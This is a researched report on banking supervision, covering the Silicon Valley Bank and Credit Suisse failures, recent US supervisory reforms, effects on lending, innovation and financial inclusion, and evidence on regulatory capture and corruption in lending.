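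The authorities also had a plan for winding the bank down. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that FINMA gave Credit Suisse full marks for this planning months before the rescue. Rather than use the plan, the government pushed through a merger with the bank's rival UBS. The plan may have been sound and the government unwilling to risk it, but outsiders could learn little from the high grade about whether anyone would use the plan.

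### How predictable are failures?

The warning signs at both banks are easier to see in hindsight than they were for supervisors watching thousands of banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2024) compiled records of most US commercial banks from 1865 to 2023. Before they failed, banks typically had rising losses, weakening solvency and a growing reliance on expensive funding. Correia and colleagues later studied examination records and found that supervisors anticipate most failures with high accuracy.

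Supervisors face a difficult decision even when a warning system is accurate. Suppose that 10 of 4,500 banks will fail next year, and that the system catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It flags 99 banks, of which 90 will survive. Closing every flagged bank would do great damage, and a supervisor who waits for more evidence will usually see the bank recover. The sensible response is a mild measure, such as a halt to dividends or growth, which does little harm if the bank turns out to be sound, but SVB's supervisors did not impose even that.

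SVB was also an unusual failure. Correia and colleagues found that supervisors normally close a bank once its reported equity has collapsed. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference presentation on this research, reports that enforcement actions often restrict a bank's risk-taking and its payments to shareholders before then. But SVB's reported capital was well above the minimum until depositors ran. The ratios that usually trigger action did not include its bond losses, even though these were public and bank analysts knew about them.

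### Too lenient or too distracted?

The Fed's 2023 review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) blamed looser rules and a softer approach to supervision, as well as slow supervisors. In 2018 the Board raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 supervisors warned SVB to expect an agreement on its computer systems, but they dropped the plan because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The reviewers said it was difficult to judge how much the softer approach had affected the supervision of SVB.

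Banks argued that supervisors had spent their time on the wrong things. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, testified to the House Oversight Committee in 2023 that examination had come to resemble management consulting. He wanted examiners to focus on the core financial risks that brought SVB down.

SVB's open findings give this argument some support. The bank had 31 when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. Judging by their titles in the Federal Reserve review, 15 concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, six liquidity and one interest rates. Distraction may therefore help explain why nobody looked closely at the bonds, but it cannot explain why the six liquidity findings, which were correct, went 16 months without an order to enforce them.

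Tarullo thinks the same system can produce both faults. When agency leaders want stricter supervision, they add priorities to a list that examiners work through. An examiner who skips an item may be criticized at once, whereas a failure from an unlisted risk is unlikely and probably years away. A longer list leaves examiners less time for the unusual features of a particular bank, such as SVB's reliance on depositors from a single industry. Examiners may also issue findings on minor matters to show that they have covered an item, which gives banks a fair complaint. The failings at the banks that collapsed in 2023 lasted through both Republican and Democratic leadership, which Tarullo takes as a sign that a change of leaders would not be enough. Tarullo thinks small reforms would not be enough either, and that AI tools may ultimately be the best hope of improving supervision.

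This account of how examiners behave is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly a few case studies and conversations with supervisors. The public record also covers failures much more fully than successes, so nobody outside the agencies knows how often the same examiners, with the same lists, persuaded a bank to fix a problem in time.

Michelle Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, also calls SVB a failure of supervision and of bank management (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). She hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the case again and announced its initial findings on 18 September 2026. The firm blamed a "culture of risk aversion" among Fed supervisors and decisions spread across too many people, and it rejected deregulation as a cause, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed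 To SVB's Failure, Report Says*. Those conclusions fit the delays in the table but add little evidence so far. Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary report as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

Senators questioned Starling's independence in a letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The letter says that the firm appears to have close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 loosening of rules for large banks, and that Bowman voted for it. The 2023 review had a similar weakness, because its leader, Michael Barr, had been the Fed's vice chair for supervision during SVB's last eight months. Each review therefore came from an official with a reason to prefer one explanation, and neither is enough to establish how much the policy change contributed.

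### The US changes of 2025 and 2026

Current regulators have acted on the distraction argument. Bowman said in June 2025 that supervisors should focus on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes and documentation. The CAMELS proposal of June 2026, the examination standards that the OCC and FDIC finalised that August, and the OCC's September cap on examiner days all follow this approach. The table lists the other main steps.

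| Date | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The OCC and FDIC define an "unsafe or unsound practice" as one likely to do material harm to a bank's finances. | Proposed |
| October 2025 | The Fed plans to cut its supervision staff by 30%. | Announced |
| November 2025 | A large bank can count as "well managed" despite a "deficient" grade for governance. | Final |
| March 2026 | The agencies include more unrealised bond losses in the capital of some large banks. | Proposed |
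| April 2026 | Fed examiners need specific approval to compare one practice across several banks. | In effect |

In testimony the Fed published on 30 November 2026, Bowman cited the new SVB review and described a wider restructuring of supervision (EconoTimes, *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*, 2026).

SVB is a useful test of these changes. A supervisor who concentrated on material financial risks might have examined its bonds in 2021 instead of its computer systems. But the bank's liquidity problems began as faults in process. Its stress test used poor assumptions and its emergency funding plan was untested, while the bank was profitable and appeared to have plenty of cash. If examiners had been required to show likely financial harm, they would have found it harder to insist on repairs in November 2021.

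The change to the large-bank ratings is harder to defend. In August 2022 SVB's holding company had acceptable grades for capital and liquidity but a "deficient" one for governance, so it lost its "well managed" status, which financial groups need for some kinds of expansion. Under the new rule it would have kept that status. The limit on comparisons between banks also affects a method that was working. In early 2023 Fed staff comparing large banks' liquidity had provisionally concluded that SVB's stress test was inadequate, and they planned to recommend an urgent finding. The bank failed before they could issue it.

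The March 2026 proposal only partly addresses the capital figures that left out SVB's losses. It covers bonds that a bank says it may sell, but SVB had said it would hold most of its bonds to maturity. A bank with the same portfolio could still report plenty of capital until withdrawals forced it to sell.

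## What did strict supervision cost in lending and innovation?

Supervisors might have saved Silicon Valley Bank by forcing it to take less risk in 2021, but that kind of restraint can hurt the people who depend on banks. A cautious bank may refuse loans that borrowers would have repaid, and firms may then spend less on new ideas. Satisfying examiners may also take so much work that small banks sell up or never open. Most studies find modest harm, and one careful American study found that stricter supervision was associated with more lending. Nobody knows how many crises strict supervision prevents, so it is unclear whether the harm is justified.

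### Thin capital and the supply of credit

When an examiner makes a bank admit its losses, the effect on lending depends on how much capital the bank has to spare. Suppose two banks each have $100 million in assets and need capital of at least 8% of assets. One has $9 million of capital and the other $14 million, and examiners make each write off $2 million in bad loans. The first bank now has $7 million, which supports only $87.5 million in assets. Unless it can raise more capital, it has to shed $10.5 million of assets, mostly by lending less. The second has $12 million against $98 million in assets, so it doesn't have to cut lending.

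Several studies have found that banks restrict lending when supervision gets stricter. Correia and colleagues found that the stricter examinations of 2008, which closed failing banks sooner, also reduced credit. Cerulli, Fiordelisi and Marques-Ibanez (2023) found that banks cut their lending significantly, compared with a control group, when they merely expected a heavier supervisory burden. *Bank supervision and non-performing loan cleansing* (2025) found that after the ECB told banks in early 2018 to set more aside against bad loans, the most exposed banks got rid of old bad loans faster but also tightened their lending standards. It also found that their borrowers invested less and grew more slowly.

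Some of this lost credit would have gone to firms that would never have repaid it. *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, And Real Economic Outcomes* (Bhamidipati, Kashyap and Tantri, 2026) finds that weak banks under new restrictions cut lending most to high-risk firms. Those firms' sales and investment stayed lower because few of them could borrow from nonbank lenders instead. Low-risk firms in the same industries received relatively more credit and expanded. This shift is beneficial if the risky firms were zombie firms. But a firm with an unproven product is risky too, so the same caution could hold back innovation.

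### Europe: less investment in ideas

Banks prefer to lend against buildings and machines because a company's research and the skills of its staff are hard to seize and resell if a loan goes bad. *Out with the New, In with the Old?* (Ampudia, Beck and Popov, 2021) tested whether tighter supervision shifts firms' investment toward physical assets. In 2014 the ECB took over supervision of the euro area's largest banks after reviewing their assets, while national authorities kept supervising smaller banks. The study used this change, linking 188,600 firms in ten countries to their 294 main banks and following the firms' assets from 2010 to 2017.

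Intangible assets, such as research and staff training, were already shrinking by an average of 11.7% a year at these firms. They shrank about half a percentage point a year faster at firms whose bank moved to ECB supervision than at the others. The affected firms built up more cash and other short-term assets, and from 2015 their buildings and equipment shrank more slowly than other firms'.

The paper reports that the reform made the decline in intangible assets 4.2% to 4.5% larger. That figure is the effect, half a percentage point, divided by the average decline of 11.7%, so it does not mean that firms lost 4% of their intangible assets. Adding up the yearly effects from 2013 to 2017 gives a loss of about 2.5%. The paper also estimates that the reform cut intangible assets across the economy by 3.5%, but that figure seems to be based on the same ratio. The yearly effects would imply about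 2%.

The reform probably caused the shift. The two groups of firms had followed similar trends before 2012, and Ampudia and colleagues found no comparable shift in Denmark, Hungary or the United Kingdom, whose large banks did not come under ECB supervision. In manufacturing, the drop during the review was larger in industries that do a lot of research. Reduced lending partly explains the shift. During the review, the affected banks' lending to domestic firms fell by 6.5% compared with other banks, and it fell most at banks with little capital.

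The study is weaker evidence about innovation itself. Firms choose their banks, so the groups may differ in ways the researchers could not measure. Company accounts also miss much research spending, because firms usually record it as an immediate expense instead of an asset. And the study did not count patents or new products. It found that output per worker grew 0.18 percentage points a year more slowly at affected firms from 2015 to 2017, against average growth of 1.2%. But those firms also hired more people, so they did not necessarily produce less.

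### America: more loans to small businesses

In July 2011 the United States closed the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised savings banks and savings and loan associations, known as thrifts. The agency had a reputation for leniency, and two of the largest thrifts it supervised, Washington Mutual and IndyMac, had failed during the financial crisis. Congress moved all 708 remaining thrifts to the OCC or the FDIC, whatever their condition.

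Granja and Leuz (2022), in *The Death of a Regulator*, first checked that supervision had become stricter. Thrifts' bad loans rose by 0.37 percentage points as a share of all loans relative to commercial banks, as the new supervisors made thrifts classify loans more harshly. Formal orders became longer and more frequent, and more often required thrifts to collect better information on borrowers and monitor collateral.

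The researchers then compared thrifts' small-business lending with that of commercial banks in the same county and year, using data from 2005 to 2015. Thrifts lent about 9% more after the change. Because both kinds of bank faced the same local economy, growing local demand cannot easily explain this. The increase came from thrifts with above-average capital. Those with less capital cut their lending, most sharply where capital was below 10% of risk-weighted assets.

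Spare capital allowed thrifts to keep lending but doesn't explain why they would lend more. Granja and Leuz think the new supervisors pushed thrifts to fix poor management, which made the thrifts better at judging small firms. Among listed thrifts, executive directors became more likely to leave, and lending rose most at those that changed directors or began using formal models of credit risk. Thrifts' advertised rates on business loans fell by 0.23 to 0.30 percentage points relative to commercial banks' rates. The share of thrifts' business loans that went bad jumped at first, then fell back to about the commercial banks' level by 2015, so the extra lending doesn't appear to have been reckless.

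The 9% gain applies to only one kind of lending, and only at banks with more than $1 billion in assets. Thrifts made fewer mortgages after the change and raised their mortgage rates slightly. Small-business lending rose more where the local OCC office was used to supervising business lenders, which suggests that some thrifts were copying the kind of bank their examiners knew best. But controlling for thrifts' mortgage lending did not shrink the main estimate.

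### How both findings can hold

Capital probably accounts for much of the difference between the American and European results. Thinly capitalised banks cut back in both studies, but most of the surviving thrifts had plenty of capital by 2011, while Europe's review came soon after its debt crisis. If so, governments can tighten supervision with less harm to lending when banks have already rebuilt their capital.

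The studies also measured different things, as Granja and Leuz counted loans while Ampudia and colleagues looked at what borrowers owned. If supervisors tell banks to check collateral more carefully, banks might lend more overall but less to firms whose main assets are ideas. The American data do not show what the small businesses bought with their loans, so the extra credit may have paid for vans and shops instead of research.

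Thrifts also had more bad management to correct than most banks. Stricter supervision has less to improve at a well-run bank, but it may still bring the extra caution and paperwork.

### What compliance costs small banks

Much of the cost of complying with rules is the same whatever a bank's size. Suppose every bank needs one compliance officer who costs $100,000 a year. That is 2.5% of costs at a bank that spends $4 million a year on operations, and 0.25% at a bank ten times larger.

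*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) gives the most detailed estimates of compliance costs by bank size. It uses an annual survey in which the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of US state regulators, asks community bankers what share of each kind of expense goes to compliance. Siems compared the smallest quarter of banks with the largest. In 2024, banks in the smallest quarter each had less than $188 million in assets, and those in the largest each had more than $922 million. The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages from 2015 to 2024.

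| Share of spending that bankers attribute to compliance | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11–16% | 6–10% |
| Data processing | 17–22% | 10–14% |
| Legal | 17–31% | 14–21% |
| Accounting and auditing | 41–50% | 26–40% |
| Consulting | 49–64% | 19–30% |

The gap is widest for consulting, but staff costs matter more because salaries and benefits make up 54% of community banks' overhead, according to the Kansas City Fed. The gap of 4 to 8 percentage points in staff costs therefore equals about 2% to 4% of a small bank's total overhead. The gap in legal costs was statistically significant only in 2017.

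These are bankers' own estimates, and nobody checked them. Only about one bank in ten answered, and those most annoyed by regulation may have been the most likely to reply. Even the largest quarter of the banks were fairly small, so the survey provides little evidence of how small banks compare with national ones. The US consumer protection bureau instead studied the costs of deposit rules at seven banks, with assets from under $1 billion to over $100 billion. It also found the highest cost share at banks under $1 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Smaller Banks Face Largest Proportional Regulatory Burden* (2013), but seven banks are too few for a precise estimate.

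A 2015 survey by the Federal Reserve and CSBS estimated that compliance cost community banks as a whole 22% of their net income (Dodd Frank Update's *Compliance costs make up 22 percent of community bank net income* (2015)). All these figures include the cost of consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules, so they overstate the cost of keeping banks solvent. Bisetti found that supervision also brings a bank's owners some benefit.

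Small banks' accounts do not show an obvious surge in costs after 2008. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) found that community banks' overhead fell relative to their assets after the recession, then rose but stayed below earlier levels. Savings from better technology may have offset some of the new costs, or banks may have met them by dropping products or moving staff from lending to compliance.

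Siems cites a study by Cyree (2016) that fits this last explanation. After the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform of 2010, small banks had more staff but made fewer loans per employee and earned less. Cyree infers that compliance took resources away from lending and technology. This is about as close as the evidence comes to measuring innovation inside banks, and the study does not measure new products or services.

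### The missing new banks

The United States gained more than 130 new banks a year on average between 1976 and 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015. The drop coincided with a weak economy and near-zero interest rates, as well as the post-crisis rules that many people blamed for it. Low rates hurt new banks more than old ones because new banks have no older loans still earning higher rates and keep much of their money in short-term assets.

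In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), Federal Reserve economists Adams and Gramlich tried to separate these causes. They estimated how the chance of a new bank opening in a given county and year depended on interest rates and on local income, population, unemployment and credit records. Their main model predicts 136 new banks for 2006, close to the actual 145. When only the economic conditions are changed to those of 2013, it predicts 34, a fall of 75%. Most other versions of the model predict a fall of between 61% and 86%.

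Adams and Gramlich conclude that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to 93% of it, so the remaining 25% is not an estimate of its effect. If the economy had stayed as it was in 2006 but everything else had changed as it did from 2010, their model predicts only 9 new banks, a fall of 94%. This 94% and the 75% explained by the economy add up to more than 100% because either set of changes would have put off most founders. "Everything else" includes Dodd-Frank, any new fear of risk after the crisis, and any extra effect of rates close to zero, so the model can't isolate the effect of regulation.

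Later events have weakened the case that low interest rates were the main reason so few new banks opened. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate above 5% in 2023, and community banks' income rose with it, yet only nine new banks opened that year. Jones and colleagues, using national data from 1960 to 2023, found that technology had the largest effect. Online banking lets existing banks reach distant customers without a branch, so fewer places remain where a new bank would face little competition.

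In one model of bank entry, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the capital that new banks open with reduces the number of new banks by 57 a year from a baseline of 182. A one-standard-deviation increase in the yearly page count of the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, reduces it by 34, and the same increase in private spending on information technology reduces it by 88. Under 2023 conditions, easing the two regulatory measures (capital and page count) would add about 13 banks a year according to one passage of the paper and five or six according to its conclusion. Both estimates are small compared with the average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006.

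This model has only 64 yearly observations, and technology spending rose through most of the period, so its results may reflect other long trends, such as bank mergers. The Federal Register also covers every industry, not just banking. Still, both studies suggest that loosening the rules alone would not return the number of new banks to its earlier level. Of the regulatory changes, allowing new banks to open with less capital would probably help most, but it would also make them more likely to fail in their early years.

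### Comparing the costs with those of a crisis

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) does not count the bank failures of 2023 as systemic crises. It lists 164 crises from 1970 to 2025, including a few borderline cases, which is about three a year, or a 1.5% to 2% chance per country per year. Output fell short of its earlier trend by about 20% of a year's GDP in the median crisis before 2007, and by about 25% in the median crisis of 2007–2009.

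The damage can also last much longer. Seven years after a crisis, output is typically still about 10% below its old trend, although growth has usually returned to normal. Cecchetti, Kohler and Upper also found lasting losses after many crises. A 10% gap that lasted twenty years would add up to 200% of a year's GDP. These figures may overstate the damage, because a lending boom often inflates the trend before a crisis, and some of the lost output comes from the recession that sank the banks. Researchers use different measures of the damage and disagree about what makes it worse, according to *Determinants of the real impact of banking crises*.

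The table shows what one step up in supervisors' legal powers would be worth each year to a country with a 2% yearly risk of a crisis. The three rows use the estimate from Barth and colleagues' 52-country regression and the two ends of its 95% range.

| Change in the odds of a crisis | Yearly gain if a crisis costs 25% of GDP | Yearly gain if it costs 200% of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 59% lower | 0.3% of GDP | 2.3% of GDP |
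| 24% lower | 0.1% of GDP | 0.9% of GDP |
| 41% higher | −0.2% of GDP | −1.6% of GDP |

In Ampudia and colleagues' result, output per worker grows 0.18 percentage points more slowly for three years, which leaves it about 0.5% lower. If the whole economy lost 0.5% of GDP every year and a crisis cost 25% of GDP, strict supervision would have to prevent every crisis to pay for itself. If a crisis cost 200% of GDP, preventing one in eight would be enough.

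The 0.5% estimate is probably too high, since the affected firms also hired more workers and the American thrifts lent more to small businesses. But it would be too low if the slower growth continued after 2017. The estimates of crisis risk are no more certain, since they cover only supervisors' formal powers.

Supervision can also do less about crises that begin outside banking, as did most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in their latest update. For example, the fall in oil prices from late 2014 hit Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad. Supervisors there could have made banks hold more capital or lend less to firms that depended on oil, but they could not have prevented the shock. Rich countries tend to lose more output in a crisis, so they gain more from the same reduction in risk.

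## Who lost access to banking services?

Estimates of the loss as a percentage of GDP don't show who bears it. Strict rules leave some firms with smaller loans, but they are also one reason 1.3 billion adults have no account. Accounts tend to cost more where governments restrict what banks may do or reject new banks, and small lenders that are regularly examined lend less to women. But the best-documented loss is the closure of payment links to poorer countries, and most of it comes from rules against money laundering, which have little to do with keeping banks solvent.

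### How researchers measure access

Financial inclusion means that everyone in an economy can easily get and use formal financial services. *Macroprudential Policies and Financial Inclusion* (Deléchat, Kiyasseh and colleagues, 2020) counts microfinance lenders, credit unions and mobile money as formal. People without formal services turn to moneylenders, relatives and savings clubs.

The usual measure of access is the share of adults who have an account, which the World Bank's Findex surveys have tracked since 2011. In the latest round, which covers nearly 150,000 people, 79% of adults had an account in 2024, and lack of money was the main barrier for the rest, according to slides by the World Bank (2025). The Guardian Nigeria's *Mobile money leads Nigeria’s financial inclusion drive* reports that nearly half of adults had no account in 2011, and that those who still have none are disproportionately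 women, poor or without secondary schooling.

Account ownership is a crude measure of access, because the owner may never use the account. In *Banking Services for Everyone?* (2008), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Martinez Peria instead looked at what banks demand of customers. They surveyed the largest banks in each country in 2004 and 2005 and used answers from 209 banks in 62 countries. In the median country, a customer needed about 1% of a year's GDP per person to open a checking account, but the average across countries was 12%. In Cameroon it took more than $700, which exceeded GDP per person. Annual fees in Sierra Leone came to over a quarter of GDP per person, and banks in Bangladesh typically required more than four kinds of document.

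These demands seem to keep people out. Fewer adults had accounts in countries with higher minimum balances, higher fees or more paperwork, and the link was strongest for paperwork. Loan fees and charges for sending money abroad had no consistent link with access.

### Limits on activities and entry

Beck and colleagues compared these demands with how tightly governments restricted banking, using an index from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. Banks in more restricted systems asked for larger balances and more documents, and took longer to process loans. A one-point increase in the index was associated with a rise in the minimum opening balance from about 1% to 1.9% of GDP per person in the median country, or from 12% to about 19% in a country with the average balance. Where regulators refused more licence applications, banks also demanded more documents and made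 only larger loans. This is probably partly because banks protected from competition have less reason to pursue customers with little money.

The index is a poor measure of strict supervision, though. It also counts state-owned banks and government influence over lending, so a country may score high because its government runs banks rather than because it examines them. Formal entry requirements had no consistent link with the barriers. The regressions also leave out GDP per person, but the results were much the same when rich countries were excluded. The study doesn't test supervisors' powers or how often they visit banks.

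### Rules that help people open accounts

Some rules seem to widen access. In *Can Regulation Promote Financial Inclusion?*, Chen and Divanbeigi (2019) scored countries on their rules for microfinance, financial cooperatives, electronic money, loans secured on movable goods, and agents, such as shops, that serve customers on a bank's behalf. They then compared the scores with whether about 60,000 people in 58 countries had accounts. People in the highest-scoring quarter of countries were 12.4 percentage points more likely to have an account than people in the lowest-scoring quarter, after adjusting for income, schooling, age and sex.

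The result is fragile. Account ownership is significantly linked to the quarter a country's score falls in, but not to the score itself. The paper takes this to mean that only radical reform works, but a noisy measure could produce the same pattern. The data on rules also come from the 2017 edition of the index, while the data on accounts are from 2014, so countries with many account holders may have written better rules afterwards.

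The score counts capital requirements as well as permission to operate, so a high-scoring country may be strict, welcoming or both. A phone company needs legal permission to hold customers' money before it can offer accounts, and customers may not trust it unless the law protects that money. Consistent with this, a World Bank analysis found more accounts and more formal saving in countries with stricter consumer protection.

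Rules meant to keep banks solvent look less helpful for access. *Financial Inclusion and Global Regulatory Standards* (2015), which covers developing countries, found that disclosure standards helped inclusion while standards on capital and system-wide risk impaired it. Deléchat and colleagues used 2017 Findex survey data to study system-wide limits on lenders, such as caps on credit growth. In developing and emerging countries with more of these limits, people were less likely to use formal services and more likely to rely on informal ones. Limits on borrowers were not linked to overall access in this way. The pattern was stronger for people with only primary schooling, and women were more likely to have no financial services at all. But the study compares countries at a single point in time, and governments may impose caps because credit is already growing dangerously fast.

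### When examiners visit small lenders

The most direct evidence on supervision comes from microfinance lenders, which make very small loans, often to women. *Does Regulatory Supervision Curtail Microfinance Profitability and Outreach?* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2011) identifies which of 245 such lenders faced on-site examination. The table compares lenders that relied mainly on deposits and commercial loans for funding.

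| Commercially funded lenders | Examined on site | Not examined |
|---|---|---|
| Share of borrowers who are women | 65% | 85% |
| Average loan, as a multiple of income per person among the country's poorest | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Share of staff at head office | 51% | 18% |
| Return on assets | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The difference in returns could easily be due to chance. Cull and colleagues think these lenders protect their profits by dropping the customers who cost most to serve, since a $100 loan takes nearly as much work as a $1,000 loan. Among lenders that relied on donations and subsidised funds, those that were regularly examined did not differ significantly from the rest in loan size or in the share of women they served, but they had lower profits.

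Lenders that take deposits are far more likely to be examined, and they may have had richer customers from the start. After adjusting for lenders' size, age and methods, the gap in lending to women is still 19 percentage points at commercially funded lenders with regular examinations, but the gap in loan size disappears.

The finding about women is the better supported of the two. Cull and colleagues had bad-loan data for too few lenders to tell whether examination made deposits safer, so the comparison lacks an estimate of the benefits.

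### De-risking

Banks sometimes drop a whole group of customers rather than judge each one, a practice known as de-risking. The groups include money-transfer firms, charities and banks in countries with a reputation for crime. Banks usually do this because they fear penalties for handling criminal money. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it.

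Suppose a large American bank earns $50,000 a year from a small foreign bank's account and spends $30,000 monitoring it. If there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 million penalty, the expected penalty adds $50,000 to the annual cost, so the account loses $30,000 a year on average. The large bank is better off closing it, even though the foreign bank is almost certainly honest.

A correspondent bank holds accounts and makes payments for banks abroad. Most money crosses borders through such accounts, and a payment may pass through several correspondent banks. *New correspondent banking data*, from the central banks' Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), describes these payments as vital for trade and for migrants who send money home.

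The number of active correspondent banking links fell by 15.5% between 2011 and the end of 2017, and links for payments in US dollars fell by 23% (ABA Banking Journal, 2018). By 2019 the overall fall had reached 22%, with steeper falls in emerging economies and small island states (summarised in Risk & Compliance, *The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures releases new correspondent banking data*, 2020). The decline was largest in Latin America and smallest in North America (Central Banking, *CPMI tracks further decline in correspondent banking*). By 2022 about a quarter of the links had gone, and the decline has slowed since (Trade Treasury Payments, *Engineering resilience*, 2026).

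The volume and value of cross-border payments kept growing, so most of the money moved through other routes. Losing ten of forty correspondent banking links may have little effect on a country, but losing one of two leaves it dependent on a single foreign bank's decision. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* warns that so few links remain that the whole Pacific financial system is in danger. It lists seasonal workers, small firms and vulnerable people among those harmed.

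Most of this retreat comes from anti-money-laundering rules, not prudential supervision. A correspondent bank with plenty of capital still faces a penalty if it passes on a cartel's money. The payment data show how many links closed but not why, so the evidence for this explanation is mainly banks' incentives and their own accounts. Yellow Card's *The Correspondent Banking Crisis* attributes the retreat to the cost of complying with these rules, but Yellow Card is a payments company that competes with the correspondent banking network. Low profits and bank mergers would have closed some links anyway.

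### Lighter checks for small accounts

Identity checks shut people out in a similar way. If a full check costs a bank $40 and a poor customer's account earns it $10 a year, the bank needs four years to break even. Many poor people also lack the required documents. Under a tiered system, a customer with minimal identification can open an account with a low limit on its balance and payments, and must show more documents to raise the limit. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, allows simpler checks where the risk is low. It also has a reason to want people in the formal financial system, because cash leaves no record.

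Ghana adopted such tiers in 2015, in guidelines that also allowed companies other than banks to issue electronic money. In the Findex surveys, the share of Ghanaian adults with an account rose from 41% in 2014 to 58% in 2017, and the share with a mobile money account rose from 13% to 39%. The lighter checks can't be credited with the whole rise, since phone companies' services were spreading at the same time. Nigeria had introduced tiers in 2013, but its share of adults with accounts fell from 44% in 2014 to 40% in 2017. Lighter checks seem to work best when companies want to serve the people who newly qualify for accounts.

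### How much of the loss is due to strictness?

Poverty matters more than any of these rules. Chen and Divanbeigi estimate that doubling a country's GDP per person goes with a rise of about 12 percentage points in a person's chance of having an account, the same as moving from the bottom quarter of countries to the top on their index of rules. Many rich countries are more than ten times as rich as the poorest, which is over three doublings. Sha’ban, Girardone and Sarkisyan (2020) likewise found in *Cross-country variation in financial inclusion* that, across 95 countries, inclusion rose with GDP per person, human development, honest government and internet use.

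Weak competition is partly a result of strictness, because a regulator who refuses new licences protects existing banks. Deléchat and colleagues found more formal access where banks competed more, so strict entry rules contribute to this loss of access. A government could admit more banks and still examine all of them closely.

That leaves the drop in lending to women at commercial microfinance lenders, and perhaps some of the shift to informal credit, as the losses linked to prudential supervision itself. Neither finding comes from a natural experiment, and no comparable study covers examinations at ordinary banks. Access grew quickly while governments were rewriting bank rules after 2008. In low- and middle-income countries, the share of women with accounts rose from 37% in 2011 to 73% in 2024, according to the World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies*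 (2025). This growth suggests that tighter rules elsewhere did not stop poorer people from getting accounts, but it is weak evidence that strictness is harmless, because capital ratios in developing countries barely changed in those years.

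## When do supervisors favour the banks they oversee?

Regulators who refuse new licences protect existing banks, whether or not they mean to. Officials with broad powers could also deliberately favour bankers, politicians or firms that want loans. Across countries, firms complain more about corrupt lending where supervisors have broad powers, but those countries also tend to have weak courts and ineffective governments, and the data can't separate the causes. The American evidence is more precise. State examiners rate the same banks more leniently than federal examiners do, especially when the local economy is weak, and banks that lobby receive fewer severe orders. There is little evidence that officials go easy on banks to get jobs at them.

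### Two theories of what officials do with power

The usual argument for supervision is that officials do the monitoring that depositors can't or won't do. A supervisor who can read the loan files and dismiss managers can stop a bank from lending to its managers' friends or to firms that pay bribes. If officials mostly use their powers this way, corrupt lending should be rarer in countries that give them more power.

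The rival theory draws on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often capture the agencies that regulate them. It assumes that officials and politicians act in their own interest. A supervisor who can dismiss managers can also press them to lend to a minister's brother, and may get a bribe or a later job in return. Corrupt lending should then be more common where supervisors have more power, unless good courts and a competent civil service keep officials honest. The borrower gains most from such a loan, which the bank may make unwillingly, whereas the bank itself gains when a supervisor overlooks its losses.

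Some economists also conclude from the second theory that, if one agency is easy to capture, governments could make banks publish accurate accounts and leave much of the policing to investors and creditors, who are too numerous to bribe.

### Corruption in lending across countries

*Bank Supervision and Corruption in Lending* (Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine, 2005) used a 1999 survey that asked firms whether corrupt bank officials were an obstacle to their business. Of more than 2,500 firms in 37 countries, 65% said corrupt officials were no obstacle and 7.7% said they were a major one. On a scale from 1 (no obstacle) to 4 (major), the average answer was 3.14 in Thailand and 1.03 in Canada and the United Kingdom. The paper compared these answers with the World Bank survey's indexes of official supervisory power and private monitoring, adjusting for each firm's size, owners, industry and competitors,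 and for the country's inflation, growth and bank credit.

The estimates imply that moving a country from the 25th to the 75th percentile for breadth of supervisory powers raises the chance of a firm reporting a major obstacle from 6.8% to 9.2%. The same move on the private monitoring index cuts that chance from 11.1% to 4.9%.

The link between supervisory power and corrupt lending depends on what else the analysis adjusts for. Countries that give supervisors broad powers tend to score worse on the rule of law (a correlation of −0.45) and government effectiveness (−0.47). When Beck and his co-authors adjusted for either of these, or for national corruption, the link was no longer significant. Still, they never found that more power went with less corruption in lending. The link between private monitoring and less corrupt lending remained significant after each adjustment, though only at the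 10% level when they adjusted for the rule of law.

They also let the effect of each policy vary with the quality of a country's institutions. Private monitoring was associated with significantly less corruption in the 22 countries with the strongest rule of law and had no significant effect in the other 15. That makes sense, because investors who learn that a bank is lending to its directors' relatives need a court that will hear their case. Supervisory power brought no significant improvement even in the best-governed countries. This is less favourable than the finding from Barth, Caprio and Levine's larger survey, which left open some benefit where political institutions are very good. But 37 countries are too few to settle the difference, especially when the measures of institutions and supervision are correlated.

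As a further check, the economists used distance from the equator, ethnic divisions and years since independence as instruments for supervision. Supervisory power was again associated with more corruption, this time significant at the 1% level. The check adds little, because they chose distance from the equator on the reasoning that climate influenced the institutions European colonists built. Such institutions would affect corruption in banks whatever the supervisors did.

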